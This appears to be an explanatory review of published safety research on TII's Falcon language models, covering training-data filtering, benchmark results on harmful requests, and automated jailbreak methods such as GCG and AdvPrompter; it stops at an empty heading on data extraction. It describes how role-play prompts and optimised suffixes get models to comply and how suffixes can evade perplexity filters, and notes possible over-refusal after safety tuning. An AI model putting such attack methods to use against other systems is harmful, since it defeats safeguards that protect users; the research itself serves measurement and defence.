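# The Falcon language models in research on jailbreaks, toxicity and bias

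## What the Falcon models are and why researchers tested them

Falcon is a family of large language models that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released in 2023. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, using numbers called parameters that are adjusted during training. Falcon-7B has about 7 billion parameters and Falcon-40B about 40 billion. TII put these parameters, also called weights, online for anyone to download. In 2023 and 2024, outside researchers used the models for safety experiments. Some tried to get the models to help with harmful requests. Others measured how often the models produced insults, stereotypes or falsehoods, or tried to extract passages of the training text. The models tested are now more than three years old, so the results don't directly show how TII's current models behave.

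### The releases of 2023

TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. It first showed Falcon in March 2023, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B AI model for research*, and then opened the weights of the 40B model to researchers and companies. Gulf Business' *Abu Dhabi's TII unveils its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) carried that news on 25 May. The smaller Falcon-7B came out the same month. TII had trained it in about two weeks in early March, by the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *tiiuae-falcon-7b*. (A model card is the page of documentation that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

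TII replaced the models' first licence within days. An early version of its *Falcon-40B-Instruct* card let anyone use the models freely for research, but required a commercial agreement from any business earning $1 million a year or more from them. The article *Falcon Ascends* puts the fee at 10 percent. On 31 May, TII announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) that it was dropping the royalty and moving Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Falcon-7B has the same licence.

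Falcon-180B followed in September 2023, according to *Falcon*, a blog post by the company noze. TII released this model under a separate licence that restricts irresponsible use. The table draws on the model cards and on the technical paper TII's team published that November, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023). Developers count text in tokens, which are words and word fragments.

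| Model | Pretraining text | Further tuning | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1,500 billion tokens | none | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | as Falcon-7B | 250 million tokens | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 1,000 billion tokens | none | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | as Falcon-40B | 150 million tokens | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-180B | 3,500 billion tokens | none | TII's own licence |

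TII also released two research models called Falcon-RW, with 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters, which it trained on 350 billion tokens of web text alone. Despite the similar names, Falcon-RW-7B and Falcon-7B are different models, so a score for one does not apply to the other.

### What went into the training data, and what the filter took out

TII trained the Falcon models mostly on RefinedWeb, a dataset it built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008. Almazrouei and colleagues report the same mix for all three model sizes: 76 percent English web text, 8 percent web text in other European languages, and the rest books, online conversations, code and technical writing. But the model card for Falcon-7B lists 79 percent English and 3 percent French web text. Web text makes up more than four fifths of the data in both accounts. The conversations, at 5 or 6 percent,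 come from Reddit and similar sites.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports that processing removed nearly 90 percent of the documents in the archive. Most of this filtering was unrelated to harm and removed pages in other languages, machine-generated spam, navigation menus and duplicates. The safety-related step came first and used only web addresses. TII dropped any page whose domain was on a blocklist of 4.6 million entries, which covered fraudulent sites and adult ones (mostly pornography, violence and gambling). It also scored the words in each address using a hand-made list weighted by severity, and dropped pages based on their scores.

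Filtering by web address can remove an entire pornography site with very little computation, before any of its text is processed, but it cannot remove a racist post on an ordinary blog, because the address doesn't reveal what the post says. This gap is large because Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr are among the biggest sources in RefinedWeb, and each hosts millions of authors under one domain. A bigger blocklist would not have solved the problem, since Penedo and colleagues found that commonly used lists already block popular blogging platforms and even pop-culture sites by mistake.

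TII chose not to filter out offensive pages based on their text. Some earlier datasets discard any page that contains a banned word, but such rules easily remove medical and legal pages. Machine-learned classifiers are subtler, but Penedo and colleagues used them only to identify a page's language, arguing that classifiers can add biases of their own. They cite earlier work in which heavy filtering disproportionately removed text about or by minorities. TII therefore accepted some offensive text to avoid deciding page by page whose writing counts as offensive. That choice is defensible for a base dataset, but it leaves the cleaning to whoever tunes or deploys the model.

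Penedo and colleagues scored documents with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and found RefinedWeb about as toxic as The Pile, a public dataset that many earlier open models had used. The team notes that Perspective's definition of toxicity, "content that is rude or disrespectful", leaves out social bias and harmfulness. A politely worded stereotype, or clear instructions for a crime, would score low. According to the dataset's documentation, offensive and threatening material probably remains.

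Removing duplicates matters for tests of memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data word for word. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so TII deleted near-identical documents, then cut any run of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere, and chose not to train the models on any source more than once. Comparing the whole archive with itself would have taken too much computing power, so TII split it into 100 parts and removed duplicates within each. Across parts, it removed only pages with the same address, so several copies of a passage that appeared on many different sites could remain.

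### Base models, instruct models and safety training

Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B are base models, meaning TII trained them only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web. An instruct model is a base model trained further on example instructions and answers so that it responds to what the user asks. Safety training is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output, and a developer can do thorough instruction tuning without any of it.

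People often confuse instruction tuning with safety training, probably because the chatbots they know have had both. TII's model cards for the 7B and 40B Falcon instruct models describe the instruction-tuning data but mention no dataset intended to teach refusal. The *falcon-7b-instruct* card lists 65 percent Baize, a set of chat dialogues; 25 percent GPT4All and 5 percent GPTeacher, both sets of instructions with answers; and 5 percent ordinary RefinedWeb text. The *Falcon-40B-Instruct* card lists only Baize, mixed with 5 percent RefinedWeb.

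The amounts were small as well. For Falcon-7B-Instruct the tuning text comes to about one six-thousandth of what the base model had already read.

Some refusals may be an accidental result of the tuning data. The title of the paper that introduced Baize calls it "self-chat data", meaning conversations a chatbot held with itself. The Falcon model cards do not name the chatbot. If it had learned to decline certain requests, its conversations could include refusals, and a model tuned on them could learn to refuse too, or at least pick up the phrasing. This is a guess, but it would explain how a model with no documented safety training might still sometimes apologise and decline.

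Almazrouei and colleagues say in TII's Falcon paper, under the heading "Pretrained only", that their work mainly concerns the base models and that they released the lightly tuned versions "to demonstrate possibilities as instruct or chat models". They strongly recommend that anyone deploying Falcon first add guardrails (filters or other controls around the model) and test for bias and harm in ways that fit the intended use. They add that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones, might make the models more helpful and more robust to adversarial queries. The model cards for both Instruct versions repeat the advice on guardrails and warn that the models will carry stereotypes common online.

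TII had fifteen annotators give blind star ratings to answers from tuned versions of Falcon-40B across 250 prompts. The ratings recorded which answers people liked, which is a poor proxy for whether a model would help someone do harm.

TII never said it had built a safety system for the Falcon Instruct models, so a high jailbreak score for one of them does not show that such a system failed. The score may still be useful evidence of what instruction tuning does on its own, or of the risk to a company that used the model as released and ignored the advice.

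### Why researchers chose Falcon

Researchers tested the Falcon models mainly because they could download the weights. With the weights, a researcher can run the model thousands of times, keep the exact version fixed, and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Several attack methods also use the weights to compute gradients, which indicate how changing each token of a prompt would raise or lower the chance of a particular answer. They then use the gradients to search for a prompt that produces that answer. A commercial service that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities or gradients.

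Which Falcon model people used depended on its size. Falcon-7B-Instruct needs at least 16 gigabytes of memory to run at a reasonable speed, which a single graphics card can provide. TII puts the figure for Falcon-40B-Instruct at 85 to 100 gigabytes. Falcon-180B typically needs a server with eight high-end processors.

Falcon-40B was also briefly the top-ranked open model. In late May 2023 it took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, ahead of Meta's LLaMA models, including the 65-billion-parameter version. Microsoft called Falcon-7B the best model for its size when it added the Falcon models to its catalogue. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) lists the four tests that the ranking combined: school science questions, common-sense inference, a broad exam called MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a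 model's answers are true. None of these tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that complied with every such request could still rank first.

Falcon's licence also mattered. In *AdvPrompter*, a Meta paper on automated jailbreaks, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) tested Falcon-7B-Instruct alongside five other open models. They had wanted to include every leading open model, but left some out because their terms of use were unclear about research. A vague clause on misuse might seem to forbid attacking a model, even for research. Apache 2.0 has no such clause, and even TII's short-lived first licence allowed research without charge. However, a set of models chosen partly for their terms of use is not a representative sample of open models.

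### Jailbreaks, success rates and judges

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It can be a role-play story, a claim of good intentions, or a string of apparent gibberish found by a computer search. Researchers usually start from a fixed list of harmful requests, try the jailbreak on each, and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which they judge that the jailbreak worked.

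The attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on how many attempts researchers allow. Suppose a team tries one attack prompt on each of 100 harmful requests and the model complies with 20, for an ASR of 20 percent. If the team then makes ten attempts per request and counts each request where at least one works, the count might rise to 65, for an ASR@10 of 65 percent, even though the model is no weaker. Paulus and colleagues defend the second measure because a real attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. That seems right, but an ASR@10 can't be meaningfully compared with another paper's single-attempt rate.

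Suppose also that the model would have complied with 15 of the original 20 requests if asked directly. By the definition above, only five of those successes are jailbreaks. Counting the other 15 hardly matters for a model with heavy safety training, because it refuses nearly everything when asked directly. But such requests could make up most of the score for Falcon's Instruct models, and an ASR is hard to interpret without the compliance rate for plain requests.

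Researchers also need a way to judge whether an attack succeeded. They can use a person, a second language model with scoring instructions, or a list of keywords. The keyword method is the simplest and counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a phrase typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Paulus and colleagues used it as their default, but show that it makes errors in both directions. One response opened with an apology and then gave harmful details, but the keyword list scored it as a refusal. Another offered advice on preventing cyberbullying and was scored as a successful attack. A rambling or off-topic reply can also be mistaken for compliance, which is a particular worry with a small model like Falcon-7B-Instruct.

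Researchers sometimes test a model with an attack built on a different one. If the attack still works, it is said to transfer. Attackers usually target closed commercial models this way, developing a prompt against an open model, whose weights are available, and then trying it on the closed one. Falcon can be either the source or the target of a transferred attack. An attack fitted to Falcon-7B-Instruct shows what a determined person with the weights can do, while one that transfers to it from another model shows that even someone who has never studied Falcon could attack it successfully.

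## How Falcon responded to openly harmful requests

Falcon-40B-Instruct gave almost no unsafe answers when researchers asked it for help with something plainly harmful without using a jailbreak. On a much larger benchmark, about one in eight answers from the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct was unsafe. The two results come from different models, prompts and judges, and only the first resembles the behavior of a model with safety training.

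### One unsafe answer in 100

*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) presents 100 short English prompts that nearly any chatbot should decline. Twenty prompts cover each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are commands, such as a demand for bomb-making instructions. The team tested 15 models, 11 of them open. Each model received every prompt twice, once alone and once after a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to avoid harmful or unethical content. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 responses as unsafe or not. All three agreed on 92 percent, and a majority vote settled the rest.

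The results list Falcon-40B-Instruct as "Falcon (40B)". The team tested only tuned models, and its appendix quotes the Instruct version's model card. Falcon-40B-Instruct gave one unsafe response without the system prompt, in the child abuse area, and none with it. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had put through several rounds of safety training, gave none in either condition. Without the system prompt, Mistral 7B gave 49 unsafe responses and Dolly v2 gave 69.

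Falcon-40B-Instruct failed on one of the 100 prompts, and Llama 2 failed on none. If the prompts were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from almost 0 to about 5 percent for Falcon and from 0 to nearly 4 percent for Llama 2. The test therefore can't distinguish the two models, though it easily distinguishes both from Mistral. On child abuse alone, where Falcon failed on one prompt of 20, the interval reaches 25 percent. These intervals understate the uncertainty because the prompts were not a random draw. One member of the team wrote them and the others edited them.

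Vidgen and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not guarantee that a model poses no risk. Because they made the prompts deliberately blunt, a model that fails them will probably fail subtler requests too, but passing them is weak evidence of how it would handle a disguised request.

Falcon's other 99 responses were not necessarily refusals, because the annotators also marked garbled or irrelevant answers as not unsafe, along with a few that complied too badly to be of any use. The team set the randomness of the output close to zero, so it saw roughly the most likely answer to each prompt. Asking repeatedly at a higher setting would produce more varied answers, some perhaps worse.

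### Where the refusals may have come from

Falcon-40B-Instruct had a near-perfect score, although TII reported no safety training for it. Its refusals most likely came from the Baize dialogues used to tune it, because ChatGPT wrote them. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Baize*, started each dialogue with a question from Quora or Stack Overflow and generated 111,500 dialogues for about $100.

Xu and colleagues used this data, with some additions, to tune Meta's LLaMA, and the resulting chatbot learned to decline requests in the way ChatGPT does. When asked which poison to use on a neighbour's dog, it apologised and refused to give advice on harming animals. Alpaca-13B, another tuned LLaMA, named a poison. Xu and colleagues attribute their model's refusals partly to imitation of ChatGPT and partly to a system prompt that instructed the model to decline unethical topics. They caution that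 changing this prompt could remove the guardrails. Vidgen's team got 99 acceptable responses from Falcon-40B-Instruct without a system prompt, so of these two explanations, only imitation could apply to Falcon.

Experiments on other models offer some support for this. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs, the same amount that TII reports for Falcon-40B-Instruct. The models gained little or no knowledge but copied ChatGPT's style closely. With more tuning data, they also gave less toxic responses to prompts likely to provoke toxic text, which the team attributes to the models learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. A model needs no new facts to refuse a request, so refusal is mostly a matter of style, which would explain why so little tuning is enough. But the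 team measured toxicity, not refusals of harmful requests, and did not test Falcon.

The other models in SimpleSafetyTests offer mixed evidence on whether refusals in the tuning data carry over. Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, with no explicit safety steps, gave 24 unsafe responses. Wizard-Mega 13B also started from LLaMA and used overlapping data, but its developer deleted the refusals, and it gave 50. That difference is what one would expect if refusals carry over. However, Vicuna still gave far more unsafe responses than Falcon, which gave 1, so ChatGPT conversations alone don't guarantee a good score. Hugging Face's Zephyr-α and Zephyr-β gave 9 and 36 unsafe responses, though they share a base model and data and differ only in details of training.

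Inherited refusals remain an inference for Falcon, though to my mind no rival explanation fits as well.

None of these teams ran the direct test, which would be to delete the refusals from the Baize dialogues, tune Falcon-40B again and compare the two versions.

A user's report from August 2023 shows that the refusals were fairly robust but had limits. The report, *Falcon-40b-instruct is susceptible to hypothetical response jailbreak attack* (drhyrum, 2023), is in a database of AI risks run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The user asked Falcon-40B-Instruct for a plan to steal from a charity. The model refused, even though the chat demo's system prompt stated that Falcon would never decline to answer a question. When the user tried a hand-written jailbreak copied from a public website, the model produced a list of steps. The list is vague, and a strict judge might not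 count it as useful help. The entry covers one request and one reported success, so it shows that such a jailbreak could work, but not how often.

### A larger test of the smaller model

In *ALERT*, Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of about 15,000 ordinary prompts and 30,000 adversarial ones. The ordinary prompts fall into 32 categories, from tax evasion to biological weapons. The researchers began with people's attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful output, from a collection published by the AI company Anthropic. They kept each person's first message, filtered out the harmless ones, and used templates to add prompts where a category had too few. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged every response.

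The Falcon model in this test was Falcon-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard marked 88.11 percent of its responses to the ordinary prompts as safe, compared with 99.98 percent for Llama 2 7B and 75.45 percent for Mistral 7B. Tedeschi and colleagues call a model "highly unsafe" if more than 10 percent of its responses are unsafe, so Falcon-7B-Instruct narrowly qualifies. Only one of its 32 category scores, for content promoting extreme thinness, reached the 99 percent they require for "safe".

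Falcon did worst on cannabis, where 56.17 percent of its responses were safe, followed by pornography (70.00), other drugs (77.27) and firearms (77.67). Cannabis lowered the scores of nearly every model, including GPT-4, which scored 82.07 in that category. The team points out that cannabis is legal in some countries, so a developer there might reasonably drop the category. Falcon's scores for firearms and chemical weapons (80.09) are harder to excuse.

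The team created adversarial prompts by altering harmful requests in four ways and reported a separate attack success rate for each. Against Falcon-7B-Instruct, the rate was 25.60 percent for role-play jailbreaks, 17.58 percent for text added before the request, 11.65 percent for swapping or removing words, and 11.57 percent for text added after the request. The team gives no combined figure, but the simple average is about 17 percent.

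Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that all four methods easily induce the weaker models, including Falcon, to produce harmful content. This is misleading for two of the methods, added suffixes and altered words. Falcon-7B-Instruct already gave unsafe responses to 11.89 percent of the ordinary prompts, and these two methods did not raise that rate. The role-play jailbreaks roughly doubled it, which looks like a real weakness. The conclusion is more clearly misleading for Mistral, whose unsafe rate fell from about 25 percent on ordinary prompts to 6 percent under the role-play jailbreaks.

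### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The table compares the models that appear in both benchmarks, and their results are evidence against the obvious explanation that ALERT's prompts are harder or more ambiguous.

| Model family | Unsafe in SimpleSafetyTests, no system prompt | Unsafe in ALERT, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% (13B) | 0.02% (7B) |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0.82% |
| Falcon | 1% (40B-Instruct) | 11.89% (7B-Instruct) |
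| Vicuna | 24% (13B) | 4.25% (7B) |
| Zephyr-β | 36% (7B) | 22.14% (7B) |
| Mistral | 49% (7B) | 24.55% (7B, version 0.2) |

Vicuna, Zephyr and Mistral all had lower unsafe rates on ALERT, so its prompts or its judge seem to have been more lenient overall. Falcon's rate went up, probably mainly because the model changed. Falcon-7B-Instruct is less than a fifth of the size of Falcon-40B-Instruct, and about 30 percent of its tuning data came from instruction sets other than Baize. None of these studies reports results for both Falcon models on the same benchmark, so the effects of size and data can't be separated.

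The judges may also have affected the results. Vidgen and colleagues ran Llama Guard on their own 3,000 responses and found that it caught only 1 percent of the unsafe ones about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. If it missed as many in ALERT, Falcon-7B-Instruct's 94.82 percent on suicide would mean very little. It probably didn't, because it marked more than half of Alpaca's responses in that category as unsafe. Tedeschi and colleagues also checked 100 samples by hand and found 97 percent agreement with human judgment. That check is weaker than it sounds, because when most responses are safe, a judge can miss many of the unsafe ones and still agree with people nearly all the time.

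### What safety training did for a later Falcon

TII's own researchers later measured how much safety training could change a Falcon model. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) started with an instruct version of Falcon 11B tuned on the UltraChat dialogue dataset. Falcon 11B is newer than the models discussed so far.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The team had 47,077 pairs in which the better answer was the safer one. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), calculates for each answer how much more likely the model is to write it than a frozen copy of the original. It then adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the figures for the safer and less safe answers. The team compared eleven preference optimisation methods.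 One, robust DPO, allows for some pairs being labelled the wrong way round. Another, IPO, aims for a gap of fixed size so that training doesn't keep pushing the answers apart.

| Falcon 11B version | Safe on ordinary ALERT | ASR on adversarial ALERT | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, before safety training | 64.42% | 45.60% | 0.387 |
| After ORPO | 66.35% | 33.06% | not reported |
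| After NCA | 97.97% | 3.47% | 0.371 |
| After DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% | 0.373 |
| After IPO | 99.87% | 0.07% | 0.274 |
| After robust DPO | 99.86% | 0.06% | 0.387 |

Ten of the eleven methods raised the ordinary score above 95 percent. The exception, ORPO, does not use the frozen copy and barely improved the score. TII could thus easily have done this kind of safety training, at least by the time of Falcon 11B, and it needed fewer than 50,000 examples.

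Alami and colleagues report a loss of general ability, especially in mathematics, and recommend NCA (noise contrastive alignment) as the best balance. Their results only partly support these conclusions. The maths score fell under most methods, but it was already close to zero, at 0.012 out of 1. The clearest loss was in following instructions under IPO, where the score fell from 0.387 to 0.274. Robust DPO left that score unchanged and was far safer than NCA, so it looks like the better choice unless the tiny difference in maths matters.

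The safer models may have had a more serious drawback, refusing harmless requests, but the team did not report testing for it. ALERT contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The adversarial prompts are also a fixed list, so an ASR of 0.06 percent on them does not measure how the model would fare against someone who kept adapting the attack.

Falcon 11B's starting score of 64.42 percent is not directly comparable with Falcon-7B-Instruct's 88.11, because the TII team used a newer judge, Llama Guard 3. The newer judge gave somewhat lower scores to several models that appear in both papers. OLMo 7B, for instance, fell from 85.90 to 78.74, and GPT-3.5 from 96.95 to 94.3. Those drops are much smaller than the gap between the two Falcons, so Falcon 11B Instruct was probably less safe than its predecessor. This counts against the idea that Falcon's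 earlier refusals came from ChatGPT, since ChatGPT also generated UltraChat. The idea can be right only if the Baize dialogues contained more refusals than UltraChat did, or if Falcon 11B learned less from them.

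## Automated jailbreaks and training-data extraction

Automated jailbreaks had high success rates against Falcon-7B-Instruct, and in one test an attack got past the model's refusals on 98 percent of harmful requests within ten attempts. But in another test the model failed to refuse 78 percent of similar requests with no attack, so the attack may explain little of the 98 percent. Research on memorisation found that Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B repeated less of their training text than LLaMA and Mistral models did.

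### How a program finds a jailbreak

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that often looks like gibberish. A program picks the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that begins this way will usually go on to answer the request.

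If x is the request, s the suffix and y the agreeable opening, the program looks for the suffix that minimises

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole opening. The formula covers only the first few words of the answer. A suffix can therefore score very well and still produce an answer that is useless or drifts off the subject.

Because the program can't change a token by a small amount, it swaps whole tokens. At each step it uses gradients to shortlist swaps, tries a sample of them on the model, and keeps the best one. To find a universal suffix, which works on many requests, it adds up the losses over 25 requests. It can also add them up over several models, which should help the suffix transfer to others.

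Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models and two sizes of Guanaco, another chatbot built on LLaMA. They then tested the suffixes with 388 new requests on a range of other models, including Falcon-7B, though they don't say whether it was the base or the Instruct version. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, which they note may take human judgment to decide.

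Falcon's results appear only as bars in a chart. The text reports success rates close to 100 percent on "several" open models that the team had not used to build the suffixes, but doesn't name Falcon among them. The caption describes the main bars as an average over the suffixes, while the text describes them as the maximum. The paper therefore supports the claim that the attack transferred to Falcon, but not a specific success rate.

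### The score without an attack

The same chart has a bar for requests without the suffix. For Falcon, this bar matters as much as the one for the attack, because a model that seldom refuses will have a high ASR even if the suffix has no effect.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, report results for Falcon-7B-Instruct. They optimised a GCG suffix on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B, then compared each model's score with and without it. They judged the responses by checking them for about 30 refusal phrases.

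| Model | Suffix optimised on this model? | Score with no attack | Score with the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | yes | 6% | 79% |
| Guanaco 7B | yes | 31% | 95% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | no | 78% | 70% |

The suffix slightly lowered Falcon's score, although the last column alone makes Falcon look nearly as vulnerable to the attack as Vicuna. Jain and colleagues suggest that the suffix may not have transferred well. A different string, which they designed to get around a defence that breaks up tokens, raised Falcon's score to 87 percent.

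This result is also weak evidence against Zou and colleagues' explanation for transfer. With several suffixes to choose from, their attack worked on 86.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1 percent of requests to Claude 2. They suspect that it did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Most of Falcon-7B-Instruct's tuning data also came from ChatGPT, so by that reasoning the suffix should have transferred to it too. The evidence is weak because Falcon had so few refusals left to overcome.

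The 78 percent is far higher than Falcon-7B-Instruct's result on ALERT, where Llama Guard marked about 12 percent of its answers to ordinary prompts as unsafe. The requests differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring methods, since a keyword list counts rambling or harmless answers as successes. Jain's list also includes the word "illegal", so it would count full instructions as a refusal if they ended with a warning that the act is illegal. The 78 percent is best read as the share of requests that Falcon answered without the usual wording of a refusal.

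### Attacks built for Falcon itself

Paulus and colleagues attacked Falcon-7B-Instruct directly, without relying on transfer from another model. Their method, AdvPrompter, trains a second language model to write a different suffix for each request. A suffix scores well if it reads naturally and makes a compliant answer likely, with the most weight on the answer's first words. Training alternates between searching for high-scoring suffixes and teaching the second model to write more like them. The method requires the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. Once trained, the second model writes a suffix in one or two seconds, compared with 20 minutes or more for the older methods.

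The team used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou's team published, and kept a fifth of it, about 104 requests, for testing. The table gives the test results, averaged over three training runs and judged by keywords. GCG here means a universal suffix optimised on the model under attack.

| Model | GCG, ASR@1 | GCG, ASR@10 | AdvPrompter, ASR@1 | AdvPrompter, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
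| Pythia 12B | 96.8% | 100% | 80.3% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 58.5% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 98.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2% | 99.0% | 54.3% | 96.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.7% | 82.7% | 33.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% |

A single GCG attempt on Falcon-7B-Instruct failed on 41.5 percent of requests. If all requests were equally hard and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would all fail with probability 0.415^10, or about 0.00015, and ASR@10 would be over 99.9 percent. It was 90.2 percent, so attempts on some requests must have failed repeatedly. Both figures would fit if attempts always failed on a tenth of the requests and succeeded 65 percent of the time on the rest. The real pattern is surely messier, but the model seems to have refused a small set of requests fairly reliably.

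For Llama 2, ten independent attempts, each with a 1.0 percent chance of success, would have raised the success rate to almost 10 percent. The actual rate was 2.1 percent, or about two requests out of 104, so extra attempts with GCG barely helped the attacker.

When the team optimised a separate GCG suffix for each training request, even the resistant requests succeeded. The score for Falcon was 100 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for Llama 2. This is the best evidence that automated attacks could overcome the refusals Falcon-7B-Instruct did have, because the score includes requests the model would otherwise have refused.

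The single-attempt scores are much weaker evidence. The results table has no row for plain requests, and Jain's team measured 78 percent for Falcon-7B-Instruct with no attack, well above GCG's 58.5 percent and almost the same as AdvPrompter's 78.8. The two teams' figures are not directly comparable, because Paulus and colleagues used a longer list of refusal phrases, which tends to lower the score. Still, a single attempt with either method may have achieved little or nothing.

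A company running Falcon could have blocked GCG fairly easily with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Jain and colleagues tested such a filter, using Falcon-7B-Instruct to calculate perplexity. It caught every prompt with a GCG suffix and wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of ordinary instructions. AdvPrompter's suffixes would probably get through, because their average perplexity against Falcon was 10, compared with about 89,000 for GCG's.

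### How far to trust a success rate

Different teams can get very different scores from the same method. Zou and colleagues reported that a universal GCG suffix optimised on Llama 2 7B chat worked on 84 percent of new requests. When Paulus and colleagues reran the method on that model, with requests from the same benchmark, it worked on 1.0 percent. They don't explain the gap, which could come from the prompt format, the judge or how thoroughly each team ran the search. Falcon's 58.5 percent comes from the rerun, so another team might have got a very different figure.

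The judge is another source of error. Paulus and colleagues rescored some of their results with StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4 rates how specific and useful a harmful answer is, and report that overall ASR fell by 10 to 15 percent. That matches the ASR@10 figures well, but the single-attempt figures changed much less predictably. One fell by 28.5 percentage points, while GCG's score on Vicuna rose from 36.7 to 46.0 percent, even though StrongREJECT is supposed to be stricter. The team also states that the ranking of the methods did not change, but GCG went from last to first for single attempts on Mistral. They ran this check only on Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, so readers cannot correct Falcon's scores just by subtracting 10 or 15 points.

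Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translated each request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases when judged by keywords, but in 2.7 percent when judged by a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Of 50 Vicuna answers the team examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

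Their results for GCG on Vicuna bear more closely on Falcon:

| Vicuna 7B | Keyword judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 30% | 24% |
| With GCG | 90% | 34% |

The attack added 60 percentage points when responses were judged by keywords, but only 10 under the stricter Qwen3 judge. That is five requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. The Qwen3 result isn't conclusive, since Nguyen and colleagues neither validated the judge for this task nor repeated the whole experiment. But Falcon's scores have the same two weaknesses, a keyword judge and no matching score for plain requests, and a careful retest could shrink them just as much.

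An ASR@10 should be compared with the success rate of ten attempts that use no attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 a hundred times, at a common default setting for randomness. The stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Keyword matching put the figure at 100 percent, partly because it counted some incoherent answers, and an informal manual check put it at about 42 percent. Llama 2 had refused all of these requests when asked once. When Paulus and colleagues used an untrained Llama 2 to write suffixes against Vicuna, the success rate also rose with the number of attempts. Some of Falcon's rise from 78.8 to 98.1 percent may therefore reflect the variety of the suffixes more than anything AdvPrompter had learned.

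### Whether suffixes still transfer

In 2023, part of the worry about open models like Falcon was that attackers could use them to develop jailbreaks for closed models. Later results make this look less likely for GCG-style suffixes. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised such suffixes on Qwen3-4B and kept those that worked. These suffixes still succeeded in 22 to 36 percent of trials on larger Qwen3 models, but in less than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

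Their experiment tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. Getting a chatbot to answer a harmful request is a different task, so the results can't be compared directly with those from 2023. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1*, a 2024 competition report, supports the same conclusion for jailbreaks themselves, though with less evidence. Suffixes learned on Llama 2 7B chat brought no breakthroughs against the 13B version.

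Hofer and colleagues also found that choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as choosing them by gradient. This result and AdvPrompter's success without gradients suggest that access to a model's weights helps an attacker build prompts less than it seemed to in 2023. However, an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

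### Extracting the training data

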